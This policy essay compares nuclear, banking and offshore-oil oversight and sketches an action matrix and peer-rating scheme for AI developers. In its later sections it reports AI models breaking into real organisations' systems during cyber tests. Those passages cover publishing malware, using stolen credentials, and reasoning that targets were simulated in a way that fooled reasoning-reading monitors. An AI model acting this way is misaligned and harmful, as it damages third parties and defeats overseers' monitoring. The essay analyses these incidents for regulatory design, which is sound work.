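The NRC's first ratings were letter grades from A to C. Three Mile Island was getting Bs shortly before its accident, according to *Reactor Oversight Process* (Lochbaum, 2016). After the accident, the agency replaced the letters with SALP, the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance.

SALP scored each plant in broad areas such as operations, maintenance and engineering. The number of areas varied over the years between four and seven. Every 12 to 24 months, a board of three NRC managers reviewed inspection reports, performance indicators, and the licensee's enforcement record and self-assessments. For each area, the board then recommended a score of 1, 2 or 3 to the head of the regional office, with 3, the lowest, still meaning "acceptable".

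With up to two years of evidence to choose from, a board could find examples to support almost any opinion it already held of a plant. Lochbaum pointed out that a licensee could also dismiss the older examples as out of date. NRC staff now write that people saw SALP as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency.

A plant's SALP scores did not determine what the NRC did next. From 1986, the NRC's senior managers met twice a year to discuss the plants that worried them most, and put some on a public Watch List. Category 2 plants could keep running under closer scrutiny, while category 3 plants were shut down and needed the Commission's approval to restart.

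The managers had no precise criteria for the Watch List, and the list matched the scores poorly. Callan, then the NRC's top staff official, sent the table's figures to the commissioners in *Performance Issues Related to Ownership Structure* (1997). The scores are averages over five or six assessments, and lower is better.

| Reactor | Operations | Maintenance | Times on the Watch List |
|---|---|---|---|
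| Dresden 2 and 3 | 2.17 | 2.00 | 14 each |
| Calvert Cliffs 1 and 2 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 9 each |
| Fermi 2 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 5 |
| Quad Cities 1 and 2 | 2.33 | 2.33 | None |
| Millstone 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 3 |

Quad Cities scored worse than Dresden in both areas but never appeared on the list, while Dresden appeared 14 times. An average over a long period can hide a short stretch of poor performance, so the managers may have had good reasons for some of these choices. But without stated criteria, neither a licensee nor the public could tell whether they did.

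Dresden, an Illinois plant, also shows how little the Watch List could achieve. Its 14 listings, at two meetings a year, amount to seven years. A listing could bring more inspections, stern letters and bad publicity, but it set no deadline and led to no fixed next step. The Action Matrix also sets no deadline for leaving a column, but it specifies which inspection the plant must pass.

### Millstone

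Millstone had three reactors near New London, Connecticut. In the late 1980s its managers decided to cut costs to prepare for competition. They put off maintenance and let the list of uncorrected problems grow, according to an independent audit that GAO quoted in a 1997 report on the NRC's problem plants.

In May 1993 workers found a leak in a high-pressure steam line. To avoid shutting down the reactor, they tried about 30 times over 74 days to seal the leak. The attempts made it worse, and the reactor had to shut down anyway. One inspector told GAO that the senior resident inspector had recommended a shutdown, but that regional managers overruled the recommendation because they saw no legal basis for it. The NRC later fined the company $237,500, which was less than the $249,000 or more that the NRC estimated a single day of shutdown cost a licensee.

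The NRC knew a good deal about Millstone's decline. Its managers first discussed putting the plant on the Watch List in 1991 but did not do so until 1996. The NRC's Inspector General found that the company's reorganisations and improvement plans had "lulled" the NRC staff. The company would announce an ambitious plan, the NRC would spend a year or two finding out whether it had worked, and some small improvement would then make the staff less willing to act.

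In 1996 the NRC discovered that Millstone had been operating outside its approved design for many years. The resident inspectors hadn't known how far the plant had departed from that design. The NRC's chairman said the agency had stopped doing design inspections too early. In March of that year, Time magazine put Millstone on its cover. Lochbaum considers the cover the end of SALP's credibility.

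Millstone 1's scores were not alarming. It averaged 1.60 in operations, about the same as the fleet, and 1.60 in maintenance, which was better than most plants. The NRC criticised the plant's growing backlog of safety problems in its 1995 assessment, but never published it because its policy was not to publish assessments of plants that were shut down.

Salem, a plant in New Jersey, had the opposite problem. SALP had identified it as weak, with an average operations score of 2.40, the worst in Callan's table, but the NRC did not put it on the Watch List until the licensee had shut down both reactors. Of the 43 faults the NRC then required the licensee to address before a restart, 38 had existed while the plant was running.

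### What GAO and the industry wanted

GAO wanted the NRC to be tougher and to act sooner. It found that 41 reactors, 37 per cent of the fleet, had been on the Watch List at some point in 11 years, and that the NRC had known that about half of them were poor performers long before listing them. It recommended that the agency set out in advance the penalties for missing its deadlines, and that inspectors assess the competence of each plant's managers. The NRC's inspection guidance had covered management until the early 1990s, when the agency removed that part to streamline inspections.

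Industry officials told GAO that competent management was the licensee's responsibility. NRC officials agreed and added that the agency lacked the skills to judge management. Arthur Andersen, a consultancy the NRC had hired to review the Watch List process, answered that the agency could hire or train people to do so.

The industry had also resisted the use of performance indicators in regulation, the main alternative to judgement. In 1986, when the NRC was developing its own indicators, INPO urged the NRC's chairman not to adopt them for formal regulatory use. The NRC went ahead, but it later dropped an indicator that counted each plant's backlog of unresolved maintenance, because the industry objected. At Millstone, that backlog was one of the clearest signs of decline.

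Licensees understandably disliked both methods, since an opinion about a company's managers is hard to rebut and newspapers can easily print a number. But a regulator that can use neither has to wait until something goes wrong before it can act.

### The 1999 redesign

The NRC's first proposed replacement for SALP would have swapped the scores of 1, 2 and 3 for green, yellow and red. The Commission shelved it and told the staff to start again. According to Lochbaum, hundreds of people from the NRC, the industry, state governments and public interest groups attended a four-day workshop on a new framework in autumn 1998.

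The resulting paper, SECY-99-007, went to the Commission in January 1999 and proposed the seven cornerstones and a risk-based inspection programme. A follow-up, *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (Travers, 1999), added a plan for a pilot. The designers wanted to remove as much discretion as they could, so they used fixed thresholds and the Action Matrix to determine the NRC's response. The thresholds also defined a level of performance that needed no attention beyond the baseline inspection (NRC, 2000).

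The staff used past performance to set the threshold between green and white for each indicator, placing it so that about 95 per cent of reactors had been performing better. They based the yellow and red thresholds largely on risk, which helps to explain why a reactor would need so many scrams to turn red.

The Commission ended the Watch List in April 1999 and approved the new concepts and the pilot in June. In spring 2000 all five commissioners voted to start the programme nationwide, and Chairman Meserve's vote also approved ending SALP.

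The redesign partly satisfied both GAO and the industry. GAO got a response that no longer depended on how long senior managers were willing to wait. The industry got predictable rules, and the NRC still did not grade the industry's managers.

Long shutdowns became much rarer under the ROP. During SALP's two decades, more than three dozen reactors stayed shut for over a year while their owners fixed safety problems. Lochbaum counted only two in the ROP's first 16 years. He suggested that clearer expectations might have led owners to fix problems sooner, but that the new programme might also be less aggressive. Plants were also becoming more reliable for other reasons, so the ROP can explain only part of the decline.

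### The three systems compared

| | CAMELS | NRC Action Matrix | INPO rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Federal and state bank examiners | The NRC | INPO staff and people on loan from other plants |
| On what evidence | Financial data, and examiners' view of management | Figures the licensee reports, and inspection findings | Plant data, and watching people work |
| Rule or judgement | Judgement, within written definitions | Mostly a rule, once the NRC has set the colours | Judgement |
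| Who sees the grade | The bank and its supervisors | Everyone, except for security details | INPO's members; NRC staff and the insurer can read reports |
| What follows | Limits on mergers and branches, enforcement, premiums | A set level of extra inspection | Pressure from other chief executives, closer monitoring, premiums |
| How fast it changes | Usually after an examination, every 12 or 18 months | Quarterly, or when the NRC settles a finding | After a visit, about every two years; monitoring continues in between |

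The Action Matrix also relies on judgement, but at an earlier step. At Arkansas Nuclear One, competent analysts gave the same accident three different colours. But they had to publish their assumptions, and Entergy could dispute them one at a time, which nobody could do with a SALP score of 2.

### Does judgement catch decline earlier?

The best evidence that examiners' judgement can reveal problems early comes from Peach Bottom, where INPO's evaluators recognised poor management in December 1984, more than two years before the NRC closed the plant. At Davis-Besse, the rules produced only green results while acid was eating through the reactor's lid. An evaluator free to ask why the plant had lost so many engineers would at least have had a reason to look harder.

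The Watch List is evidence against relying on judgement, though. An NRC review found that the indicators of many listed plants had clearly worsened one or two years before managers listed the plants. Using a simple rule based on those indicators might have identified these plants sooner than experienced officials did. It would also have raised some false alarms, because Arthur Andersen found ten plants with similar indicators that were never listed, though some of these may have had real problems that the managers missed.

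At Millstone, the NRC's staff recognised the decline but kept giving the company more time. Bank supervisors can do the same. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

Judgement is much easier to justify when it only sets the grade than when it also decides the regulator's response. SALP and the Watch List left both decisions to the NRC's managers, who could always find a reason to wait for the next improvement plan. A regulator could instead let experienced examiners grade a company's management, but fix the consequences of a poor grade in advance. CAMELS comes closest to this, because some of a bank's permissions depend directly on its rating.

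The more a grade based on judgement hurts a company, the harder the company will fight it. Banks want to limit the management rating partly because it can block a merger. A milder consequence, such as an extra inspection, would be easier to defend. If the examiner were wrong, the company would have lost some staff time, and the inspectors would have learned that the plant was in better shape than they thought. INPO already does something similar when it monitors a plant more closely because of a forecast.

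The dispute over evidence would remain, because a finding that "the managers don't listen to bad news" depends on interviews and the examiner's experience, while a broken pump can be shown to a judge. The proposed CAMELS rules would no longer make how well a bank responds to its auditors and supervisors a separate factor in its management rating. GAO found slow responses to known problems at Millstone, Salem and Cooper, the three plants it examined most closely. Responsiveness seems an odd factor to drop, since it is one of the few aspects of management that leaves a written record.

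### Grading a company's finances

Most of CAMELS measures a bank's finances, because a bank that runs out of money has failed. A nuclear plant's finances affect safety less directly, through the maintenance and staff its owner can afford. The NRC reviews a company's finances when it first issues a licence and when a licence is transferred, but it does not regularly use financial information to oversee safety, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025). No column in the Action Matrix depends on financial information.

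NRC officials told GAO that inspection findings and plant performance reveal safety problems better than financial accounts do. They and INPO expected that the indicators would probably get worse if an owner cut spending on safety systems.

A 1996 review partly blamed weaknesses at the Maine Yankee plant on pressure to produce cheap electricity, so the NRC asked whether plants with similar owners also performed badly. Callan sorted the fleet into five ownership groups and found no obvious connection between ownership and performance. Government-owned plants had the worst average scores, although they had no shareholders to satisfy. But ownership is a crude measure of financial pressure, because a company's wealth doesn't determine how well it funds a plant's maintenance.

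The officials are probably right that spending cuts show up in the indicators eventually, but the delay can be very long. Entergy cut staff at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2007, and the serious findings came after the 2013 accident. Davis-Besse lost 95 engineers over ten years while its indicators stayed green. A financial grade might have been unfair to some owners, but even a yearly count of engineers and overdue repairs would have given the NRC a reason to ask questions at both plants.

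## An action matrix for AI developers

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, already publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which a panel of experts gives leading AI developers letter grades. A low grade may embarrass a company or put off recruits, but it has no legal consequences, such as inspections or a delayed release.

Outside graders also know little beyond what the companies choose to tell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and public products. Such information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened a bad result.

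A grade that worked like the NRC's would need areas to grade, indicators for developers to report, inspectors with access, a scale for rating the significance of findings, and a table that sets the regulator's response. Nobody appears to have proposed that combination for AI. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers often treat the NRC as a possible blueprint but focus mostly on its structure and powers. The matrix below is therefore only an illustration, which combines the NRC's rules with separate ideas for AI.

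### Whom and what to grade

The NRC grades companies that hold its licences. AI developers don't need a licence to train a model, so a regulator would need another way to decide which developers to grade. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover companies that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in a year. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) prefer a test based only on the company, such as whether it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They argue that the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to danger, because small models now match much larger ones released a few months earlier.

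ARI sorts the risks by type of harm: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation, and loss of control. The NRC's reactor-safety cornerstones follow the stages of an accident. The NRC's approach seems the better model for grading developers, because one weakness, such as a monitoring system whose alerts nobody reads, could contribute to all five of ARI's harms. Four graded areas might be enough to start with.

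| Area | Indicator a developer could report | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model security | Number of people able to copy an unreleased model | A former contractor's account still gives access |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Share of new models tested before staff start using them | Staff used a model widely before its cyber tests were finished |
| Internal oversight | Share of AI agents' work that a person examined | Nobody read a monitor's alerts for two weeks |
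| Incident response | Days between an incident and its discovery | The company waited a month to warn a victim |

Existing law already covers much of this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers to publish a safety framework describing how they test and control their models. ARI points out that these laws don't guarantee that the framework is adequate, and it wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards.

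OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law based on what the three state laws have in common, which would override state rules on the same risks. Its duty to report critical incidents covers only "deployed models". Several models that broke into outside systems in 2026 were still in testing, so this wording might not have covered them. ARI's version treats internal use as deployment, which closes most of this gap.

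### Indicators without colours

ARI wants developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated their own research. They would report the share of computing power that AI systems use autonomously and the share of the results that people check. If anything major changed between reports, developers would have to tell the government within four business days.

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures of this kind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. These figures resemble the performance indicators used in nuclear oversight, but neither company has proposed a threshold at which such a figure would make it slow down.

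The NRC could set its green thresholds from the past performance of about a hundred reactors. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) counts only about five frontier AI developers in the United States. Five companies are too few to show what normal performance looks like, and last year's figures may be a poor guide to this year's models. A regulator would have to choose most thresholds by judgement, and each company would know which rivals a threshold would hurt.

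### Inspectors with access

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has come closest to inspecting a frontier developer, but largely on the developer's terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions.

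METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason to redact evidence, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

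In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. METR has no legal power to act on either judgement, whereas an NRC inspector with a similar concern could start the process of assigning a colour to a finding.

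Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance an audit can provide, and regard the lowest as the best of current practice. They want the leading companies to move soon to the next level, where auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole organisation. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

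Public authorities are gaining access too. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. American developers have so far worked voluntarily with the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI proposes making a CAISI evaluation compulsory before the release of the most capable models. ARI also proposes a permanent team to examine developers' safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Examiners inside the company are needed because testing a model can reveal a dangerous capability but not that staff skipped a test.

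Examiners could also measure things that no company reports. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an auditor without help from AI. If auditors choose the work at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Here f is the share of a company's work that its own staff can't explain, and n is the number of audits. If f is 25 per cent, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of detection, but if f is 5 per cent, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. A modest programme would therefore catch a company that had lost track of its research but could easily miss one that was only starting to lose track.

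### Fixing the response in advance

American proposals give the government either weak powers or drastic ones. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block it, and a developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan notes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines. According to Khan, Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. ARI's proposal would let senior officials immediately halt dangerous work with an order that lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.

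ARI also provides for milder steps, such as a special examination after an incident or a whistleblower's report, and each company's framework would have to include thresholds and responses. But developers would have no common table showing which results lead to which responses. ARI writes that the Trump administration already regularly uses "unspecified criteria" to prevent the release of frontier models. The criteria for the NRC's Watch List were also unspecified.

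Bodkin and colleagues come closest to an action matrix. Their auditors give each piece of research a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure pauses the release of every system that depends on the work. Repeated failures suspend the responsible unit's right to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases. The restrictions last until auditors verify the remedy or the company wins an appeal. The audits cover only whether staff understand their work, but the same method could apply to other areas.

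An equivalent of the NRC's table might look like this.

| Column | Entry | Examination | Limits on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All green, apart from white findings the developer identified itself | Routine | None |
| 2 | Any other white result | Examiners check the developer's explanation of the cause | None |
| 3 | One yellow | Examiners also look for the same weakness elsewhere in the company | The activity that failed stops until repaired |
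| 4 | Two yellows or one red | Examiners review the whole company, including staffing and management | Public list of promised actions; no release or wider internal use of a more capable model until examiners verify them |
| 5 | Regulator no longer trusts the developer to control its models | Permanent oversight | Training and internal use of frontier models stop |

The limit in column 4 has no exact nuclear counterpart. Arkansas Nuclear One ran the same two reactors throughout its more than three years in column 4. In that time, an AI developer without this limit could build several generations of more powerful models while examiners were still investigating the old ones. Developers would fight this limit harder than any other. A regulator would need more examiners than anyone now has to avoid imposing it for months longer than necessary.

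The ratings could be public even if much of the evidence was not. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest publishing the ratings, sharing detailed findings only with the company, and classifying details of dangerous capabilities. The NRC handles security findings similarly.

### Grading the 2026 break-ins twice

The choice of criteria can matter more than any other part of the design. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. It later found a fourth incident, from January. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

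Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed during the hour or so it was available, then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified the target as real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

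Both of the scales below are defensible. The red threshold for harm comes from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the other thresholds are invented.

| Colour | By harm done | By safeguards that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Model entered no outside system | One safeguard failed, but another kept the model inside the test |
| White | Model entered outside systems and did limited damage | Model left the test, but the developer stopped it before it entered anyone's system |
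| Yellow | Essential service interrupted, or losses above $10 million | Model entered an outside system, and the developer noticed within a week |
| Red | Mass casualties, or damage above $500 million | Model entered an outside system, and the developer took longer than a week to notice |

All four incidents appear to be white when judged by harm. Anthropic found them itself by searching about 141,000 test records and then a further set that the first search had missed. White findings that a company identifies itself don't count in the matrix, so Anthropic would stay in column 1, and an examiner would only review its analysis.

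When judged by the safeguards that failed, the incidents share one underlying failure, so a regulator could reasonably treat them as a single finding. The tests were not sealed off from the internet, and nobody was watching the logs closely enough to stop the runs. The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July dated from April, and Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August. The finding is red, and the exemption for self-identified problems covers only white findings, so Anthropic would go to column 4. Examiners would then review the whole company, and Anthropic could not release a more capable model until they had verified its promised repairs.

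The incidents are the same in both gradings. Raising the limit for noticing a break-in from a week to a month wouldn't change the colour, because the January incident went unnoticed for about six months or more.

At a regulatory conference, Anthropic could argue that an outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. But the rig that collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One also belonged to a contractor, and the NRC still cited Entergy. A better argument is that Anthropic ran the tests without the filters it puts on released models, and that the filters on one of its newer models would have blocked the three main incidents. But without the filters, the main protection was the test's isolation, and Anthropic accepts that more careful checks of the internet connections could have revealed the problem sooner.

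Grading by safeguards is closer to the NRC's method. The hole at Davis-Besse injured nobody but still received a red finding, because the agency bases the colour on the added risk rather than the harm done. The weakness of this scale is that it treats the escape of a weak model as severely as the escape of Mythos 5. A regulator could assign a less severe colour for less capable models, but it would need an agreed way to measure capability.

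Anthropic's own assessment took a third approach, rating the models' behaviour in the three main incidents from red to green. Mythos 5 received the worst ratings. Opus 4.7 received nothing worse than yellow, although the company's July account had described its incident as having the most serious impact.

Anthropic also changed its diagnosis, which is a good reason for examiners to check a developer's explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about the evidence that the targets were real. Entergy's first investigation at Arkansas Nuclear One similarly concentrated on the contractor's mistakes. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to records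 and employees for its own investigation, initially for eight weeks, but it did so voluntarily.

A separate case would be hard to grade on either scale. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The NRC makes findings only about a licensee's own failures, so a regulator copying it would have to decide whether a developer is responsible for its model's behaviour in someone else's test.

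### The missing risk model

The most serious objection to grading AI developers this way is that the grades would have no solid basis. The NRC's estimates of core damage frequency draw on decades of records of how often similar pumps, valves and generators fail. Nobody has an accepted list of the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe, let alone the probability of each step in them.

Basic measurements are missing too. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to speed up its own development, although both are central to OpenAI's plan. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one AI researcher thought that making a red line more concrete makes it less relevant to the danger people are worried about.

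Anthropic's follow-up work illustrates the difficulty. The company rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how often they would do the same on a real system. This makes the rates harder to interpret than the failure rates a nuclear analyst uses, since a pump doesn't behave differently because it is being tested.

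AI safeguards may also fail together. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, and a monitor misses one dangerous act in 100. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous act gets past the monitor once in 100,000 runs:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

But Anthropic found that some of its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. If the monitor always makes the same mistake as the model, the true figure is one in 1,000, a hundred times worse. Nuclear analysts face the same problem when failures share a cause, but they have far more data for estimating it.

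Without a risk model, the colours are also hard to compare. If nobody can say whether a yellow for model security is as dangerous as a yellow for testing, a table that treats two yellows as equal to one red is close to arbitrary.

The NRC already colours security and emergency-planning findings without calculating a risk, based on what failed and how badly. The scale based on failed safeguards works the same way. This is a strong argument that an AI matrix could assign colours without a risk model. It is a weaker argument that the colours would mean anything, because the NRC also has a risk scale that indicates roughly how serious a yellow should be, and an AI matrix would not.

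The NRC is also extending graded oversight to advanced reactors, which have little operating history. It says its programme for overseeing their construction will include performance monitoring, a significance determination process and performance assessment. This is only a limited precedent for AI developers, because engineers understand the physics of a new reactor much better than anyone understands a large AI model.

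The best reply is to grade the developer's practices rather than the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that safety often depends on the systems and procedures around a model. A company might fail to vet employees who could sabotage its systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety check, and no test of the model would reveal either. They also warn that rules triggered by a model's dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for them. Nguyen and colleagues similarly want to certify processes and continuous monitoring, because a test result can go out of date as soon as the model changes.

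An examiner doesn't need a theory of machine intelligence to find out whether anyone checked that a sealed test was really sealed. But good practices are only indirect evidence of safety. Anthropic audited its models before release and still had no warning that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. A green grade for practices would mean the developer was competently doing what the rules required, but the public could easily take it to mean the models were safe. Davis-Besse's green results were misleading in much the same way.

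Nuclear risk estimates are also less exact than their colour ratings suggest, as the dispute over the Arkansas Nuclear One accident showed. The ratings were still useful because they committed the NRC to a response that senior managers could not keep postponing. An AI regulator could get the same benefit from much cruder rules, provided it didn't present them as measurements of risk.

Better records could eventually supply some of the missing data. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a legal duty to report AI incidents, drawing partly on a comparison with civilian nuclear power. But counting incidents requires an agreed definition, and Khan points out that OpenAI's plan does not define "critical safety incident". Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident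 was still not settled.

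## Confidential peer ratings and insurance for AI developers

In an AI version of INPO, developers would grade one another confidentially, with an insurer and a regulator backing the system. Researchers have proposed parts of this. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an industry body, but they are modeling it on a regulator of stockbrokers rather than on INPO.

### The proposals so far

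In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager drew four lessons from voluntary safety work in aviation and four from nuclear power. They think such initiatives can use companies' expertise and money without overburdening them. Five of their seven recommendations are for industry consortia, and the other two are for national regulators.

One of those consortia is the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. It coordinates its members' work on managing risk and publishes technical reports on subjects such as preventing the misuse of models. According to Lawfare, every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it, but membership is voluntary and the forum has no statutory authority or government oversight.

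INPO has no statutory authority either, and its membership is formally voluntary. But the forum lacks INPO's power to send evaluators into a member company, grade what they find, share the grade with the other chief executives, and put the company's insurance at risk if it refuses to improve.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) come closer to supplying such powers in the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They studied seven American security regimes, including one in the nuclear industry, and sketched an industry-run certification for AI developers that would cover only security. A developer would register its model and assess itself, an outside auditor would check the assessment, and a committee would decide whether to certify. They rated this scheme medium-low both for the security it would achieve and for likely compliance, because a company would lose little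 but reputation by staying out. They rated a government-enforced regime high on both.

The companies based their own plan on a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Thomas (2026) proposed in April that the government supervise a similar self-regulatory body for AI. Google adopted the structure in June. In July Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for a body that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, with independent experts reviewing models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

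A draft executive order for a public-private body then stalled. Li's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the negotiations, attributes this to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that this work was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight, by early 2027 at the latest.

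The proposed body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would accredit outside auditors. The table compares it with the other bodies.

| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | RAND's certification | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every nuclear utility | Most leading developers | Developers that volunteer | Not settled |
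| Checks | Visiting teams that include other plants' staff | No inspections | Outside auditors and a committee | Accredited auditors; perhaps its own tests |
| Grade | 1 to 5 | None | Certified or not | None announced |
| Who learns the result | Members' executives, the insurer, some NRC staff | Not applicable | Everyone, through a public registry | Not settled |
| Strongest sanction | Suspension, and probably loss of insurance | None comparable | Public loss of certification | Not settled |

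FINRA is much stronger than the planned authority would be. It gets its power from the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that a brokerage FINRA expels may have to leave the industry. The planned authority would have no similar backing. In that respect it would be more like INPO and would need the same informal sources of power.

### Offshore oil's version of INPO

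The oil industry has already tried to copy INPO. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. The presidential commission on the disaster considered whether the industry should set up its own INPO.

*Changing Business as Usual* bases its case for an INPO-style body for offshore drilling on three similarities with nuclear power. The drilling industry's reputation depended on its worst company. The companies could easily afford a serious inspectorate and could pay experts more than the government did. They also drilled on public land under the sea, so the government could make membership a condition of access.

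The commission also saw why an exact copy of INPO might fail in the oil industry. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, whereas oil companies kept moving into new waters with new equipment. There were also many oil companies, from global firms to small independents. The companies worried that inspectors on loan from rivals would see trade secrets, and that cooperating on safety might lead to antitrust lawsuits.

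The commission insisted most firmly that the new body stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote the industry's technical standards and lobbied for it. API had resisted a rule requiring every company to have a complete safety management system. Industry insiders told the commission that API's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies operated in both.

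In 2011 API founded the Center for Offshore Safety and kept it in-house. The centre accredits auditors, who check members' safety management systems, and publishes combined incident figures. This work is useful, but the centre does not rate companies in front of their peers, and the government never made membership a condition of drilling. In 2016 a National Academies committee on offshore safety culture was still calling for an industry safety body independent of API.

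The oil industry thus kept the parts of INPO that burdened its members least. The AI developers' plan could easily end up the same, because accrediting auditors and writing reporting standards are also its least controversial tasks. According to Li, the founders had discussed appointing outsiders such as former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice to senior posts and the head of the evaluator METR as a scientific adviser, though they had not approached everyone on the list. Respected outsiders would help, but the companies would presumably still pay for the body. INPO's members also pay for it, but they leave lobbying to a separate trade association.

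### One company's accident

INPO's members believed that an accident at any plant could ruin all of them. AI developers have begun to face a similar risk. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI software, during a security test. The reaction extended well beyond OpenAI. By the end of September, six companies, including Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, had signed safety commitments at the White House, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

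Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island to damage the whole industry, just as fatal plane crashes have reduced demand for flying in general. But he also explains why a shared reputation can make companies more careless. Each company pays the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so it is tempted to rely on the precautions of others. The nuclear companies needed INPO's inspections partly to prevent this.

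A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to keep quiet. Trout recounts that the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose bad practices at both companies. The two companies abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners who wanted no more publicity.

The threat shared by AI developers is still partly hypothetical. An accident bad enough to bring a ban or a long halt would hurt every developer, but after a smaller one customers could move to a competitor. Because an AI company might gain from a rival's accident, which a nuclear utility could hardly expect to do, it has less reason to help a struggling rival improve.

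### Rivals, secrets and competition law

When INPO began, most utilities sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so they had little to lose by showing another utility how they maintained a pump. INPO later survived the sale of many plants to competing companies, so it can work with some competition. But those companies still sold an identical product, and none could win customers with a secret way of making electricity.

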